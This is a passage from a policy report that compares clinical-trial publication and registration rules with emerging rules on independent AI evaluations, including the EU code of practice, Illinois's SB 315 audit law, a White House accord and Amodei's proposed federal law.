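The editors' rule covers publication and access to data, and leaves ownership of inventions, liability, payment and termination to the parties. It would be hard to copy directly for AI, because evaluators mostly publish on their own websites and don't need an editor's approval. A regulator could do something similar by refusing to count an outside evaluation as evidence of safety if the developer had the power to suppress it.

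### Conditions on NIH grants

In December 1999 the NIH issued principles for the institutions it funds. Recipients were not to let a company approve or edit their publications. They could accept a delay, generally of 30 to 60 days, so the company could file a patent application or check the manuscript for its confidential information.

Under the principles, a university that had developed a research tool with NIH money was also not to demand reach-through rights from other non-profits that wanted to use it. The NIH had good reason to regulate universities as providers as well as recipients, because its working group had observed that each institution plays down the value of what it borrows and sees great value in its own discoveries.

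The principles on publication mostly reflected what universities already did. The working group had found that publication disputes were rarely intractable and that most universities would accept delays of 30, 60 or even 90 days. AUTM's later survey found that companies still kept asking for more and that universities mostly refused.

Claims on future discoveries, known as reach-through claims, were the harder problem. The principles left a serious gap there because they bound the universities that took NIH money but not the companies that supplied those universities. Agricultural biologists told Lei and colleagues in 2005 that tools were getting harder to obtain, and they were describing roughly the first five years of the principles. This is only a loose test of the principles, since many agricultural biologists rely on other funders. No published study seems to have compared contracts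 from before and after 1999. The clearest evidence that removing reach-through claims helps comes from the engineered mice, but in that case the NIH had negotiated directly with DuPont.

The working group also wanted to reduce paperwork. The University of Pennsylvania had told the group that it reviewed 425 material transfer agreements in a year, up from 197 the year before. Rutgers reported that negotiating one often took at least as long as negotiating a full research sponsorship. The principles encouraged simpler agreements but left liability and most other terms to the parties.

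The charities and public bodies that fund AI evaluators could adopt a similar condition and refuse to support work that a developer can veto. This would strengthen the position of the evaluators they fund, but a developer could still hire a consulting firm that doesn't need grants.

### Trial registration and results

A 1997 American law led to a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. It initially covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and many companies registered little. In September 2004 the medical editors announced a second rule. They would publish a trial that started after 1 July 2005 only if it had been on a public register before the first patient enrolled.

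This rule quickly increased registration. Zarin and colleagues found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 that October. The rule probably worked better than the 2001 rule because editors could check a registration number in a minute, whereas they rarely saw a contract. Sponsors also had to register before they knew the result, so they could not wait to see whether they wanted to publish.

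Congress went further in 2007 by requiring most trials of drugs and devices beyond the earliest phase to be on the register within 21 days of the first enrolment. The sponsor must normally post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, although it can get more time if the product is not yet approved. The sponsor must also disclose whether an agreement restricts the lead investigator from discussing or publishing the results. The government can fine violators up to $10,000 a day and withhold federal grants.

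Many sponsors missed the deadline. Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Only 13% had reported results within a year, and 38% had done so by September 2013. After the government clarified the rules in 2017, DeVito and colleagues studied 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported either on time or late. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but reporting had apparently improved a good deal. The government had still not fined anybody by the time of the second study, in 2020.

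The law leaves a sponsor's veto over a journal article in place but makes it less useful, because the summary results should become public anyway. The contract still covers the investigator's interpretation of those results, ownership and liability. Disclosure of restrictive agreements is the easiest part to copy for AI. A developer that cites an outside evaluation when it launches a model could be required to state whether it had the power to delay, edit or block the report.

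### Four rules and proposals for AI

Governments have done less to regulate AI evaluations, and much of what exists is voluntary.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use; binding only on companies that sign | Outside evaluation, access and time; some protection for evaluators after launch | Most confidentiality, redaction and termination terms |
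| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | A yearly audit and a published report, with redactions | Choice of auditor, price, liability and reuse |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hiring an auditor, who reports to a board committee | Nearly everything else |
| Amodei's proposal | Outline of a possible law | Outside testing, audits and evaluators inside companies | Depends on the eventual bill |

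### The EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This is firmer than the promises in companies' own safety frameworks, which Charnock and colleagues quote. Anthropic and Google provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

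Under the appendix's two main exceptions, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If every qualified evaluator refuses a developer's contract terms, the developer might report that it could not find one. Regulators could prevent this by asking what terms the developer had offered.

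The code's call for "appropriate" access is vague, but its terms for models already on the market are more specific. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access, and must not retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing their findings. A developer's disclosure policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Developers also need the evaluators' permission before training a model on the test questions or answers.

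These are good terms, and they address several problems that evaluators otherwise have to solve by negotiation. But they don't apply before launch, when evaluators have the least bargaining power. A model that a company keeps for its own staff may fall outside the AI Act.

The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office their outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A strict confidentiality clause in a contract can therefore keep a report from the regulator. The European Commission could only start enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how strictly it will read these provisions.

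### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence (*Show Your Work*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

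The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. If the framework provides for outside evaluation only "when available and feasible", an auditor will struggle to find a breach. But the auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework, and that assessment could be quite revealing.

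The redaction terms favour the developer. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer may make any cuts it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then publishes the redacted report and a summary of the findings. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law won't automatically see what the company removed. Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee had the same problem with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Legislators could fix this by giving the attorney general the full text in confidence.

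Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* sets out the timetable and penalties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is trivial for the largest companies, which may worry more about the publicity.

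The law may also not survive until the first audit. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the administration had sued a state under that order, and no suit against SB 315 has become public since. Congress could block the law too. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill from the same month that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

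### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls worked. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

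The accord has no enforcement mechanism for now, though it left open turning these steps into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Critics objected to its vague wording and reliance on self-policing, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already doing some of what they had promised.

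The commitments have since become a little firmer. In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January. They would also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

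The accord mainly affects the selection clause of an evaluator's contract, since each company must choose an auditor. Under the reported terms, the auditor's findings go to the board, with no promise that they will be made public. A company could therefore probably comply even if its contract prohibited the auditor from publishing. Such an audit may be useful to directors, who can order changes, but it would do little for outside scrutiny.

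### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law in November. It would rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI systems can take over the work of improving themselves, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that the government might get the power to block training or releases. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

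A legal duty to host embedded evaluators would change the contracts more than any existing rule does. A developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing access, and would find it harder to end an assessment because it disliked the findings. If the government could block a model, evaluators would also have somewhere to take a serious warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body, but this is of limited use if that body can't act on them.

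A law that only required evaluators to be present could leave them with weak rights to publish. Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more specific about outside review and would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. It also describes a federal law that would displace state rules on the safety functions it covers. If Congress passed such a law with a weak evaluator requirement, it could replace the Illinois audit with a lesser requirement.

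David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by burdening competitors. The charge is worth taking seriously because Anthropic already hosts METR staff, so a law requiring every developer to do the same would cost it little more. A newer company would have to vet evaluators, prepare devices and pay engineers to answer questions, perhaps before it had much revenue.

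A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would remove much of this burden from small companies. The proposal would also restrain Anthropic, because the government could block its training too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar pleas for limits on the same day. Their agreement doesn't rule out self-interest, since large companies can share an interest in keeping small ones out. Sacks's objection is a stronger argument for having someone other than the developers draft the redaction and termination clauses than for having no evaluators.

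AI regulation looks politically difficult. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Trump promised on the day of the accord not to restrict AI development.

### A legal right to platform data

A law can give researchers access without a company's consent, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request non-public data they need to study certain risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, or to judge whether a platform has dealt with those risks adequately.

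The researcher applies to a national regulator called a digital services coordinator. The Irish coordinator makes the final decision for most of the largest platforms, because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. They must also promise to make their results public free of charge.

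If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if providing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether that is good enough.

Under this procedure, platforms and researchers don't privately negotiate selection, access or refusals, and publication is a condition of getting the data. A platform can't reject a researcher for having embarrassed it in the past. The coordinator's request still sets conditions on how researchers handle the data, and the law leaves some questions about liability for leaks unresolved.

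Little is known yet about how access to non-public data works in practice, because applications opened only on 29 October 2025 and the coordinator can take about four months over each one. More is known about a companion provision, which since 2023 has entitled researchers to data that are already public on a platform. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures to get public data, which often left them with incomplete or unreliable data.

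That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. Among other things, X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting its public data automatically. The researchers' legal right overrode the contract, but the Commission took more than two years to penalise X for ignoring it.

Article 40 does not give anyone access to unreleased AI models, and a similar law for AI would have to deal with more difficult secrecy problems. But the coordinator's role would work well in such a law. Under Transluce's terms, a dispute over access or redaction can go as far as OpenAI's own oversight committee. A public official who works for neither side, and has the power to see the disputed material, could decide the same dispute.
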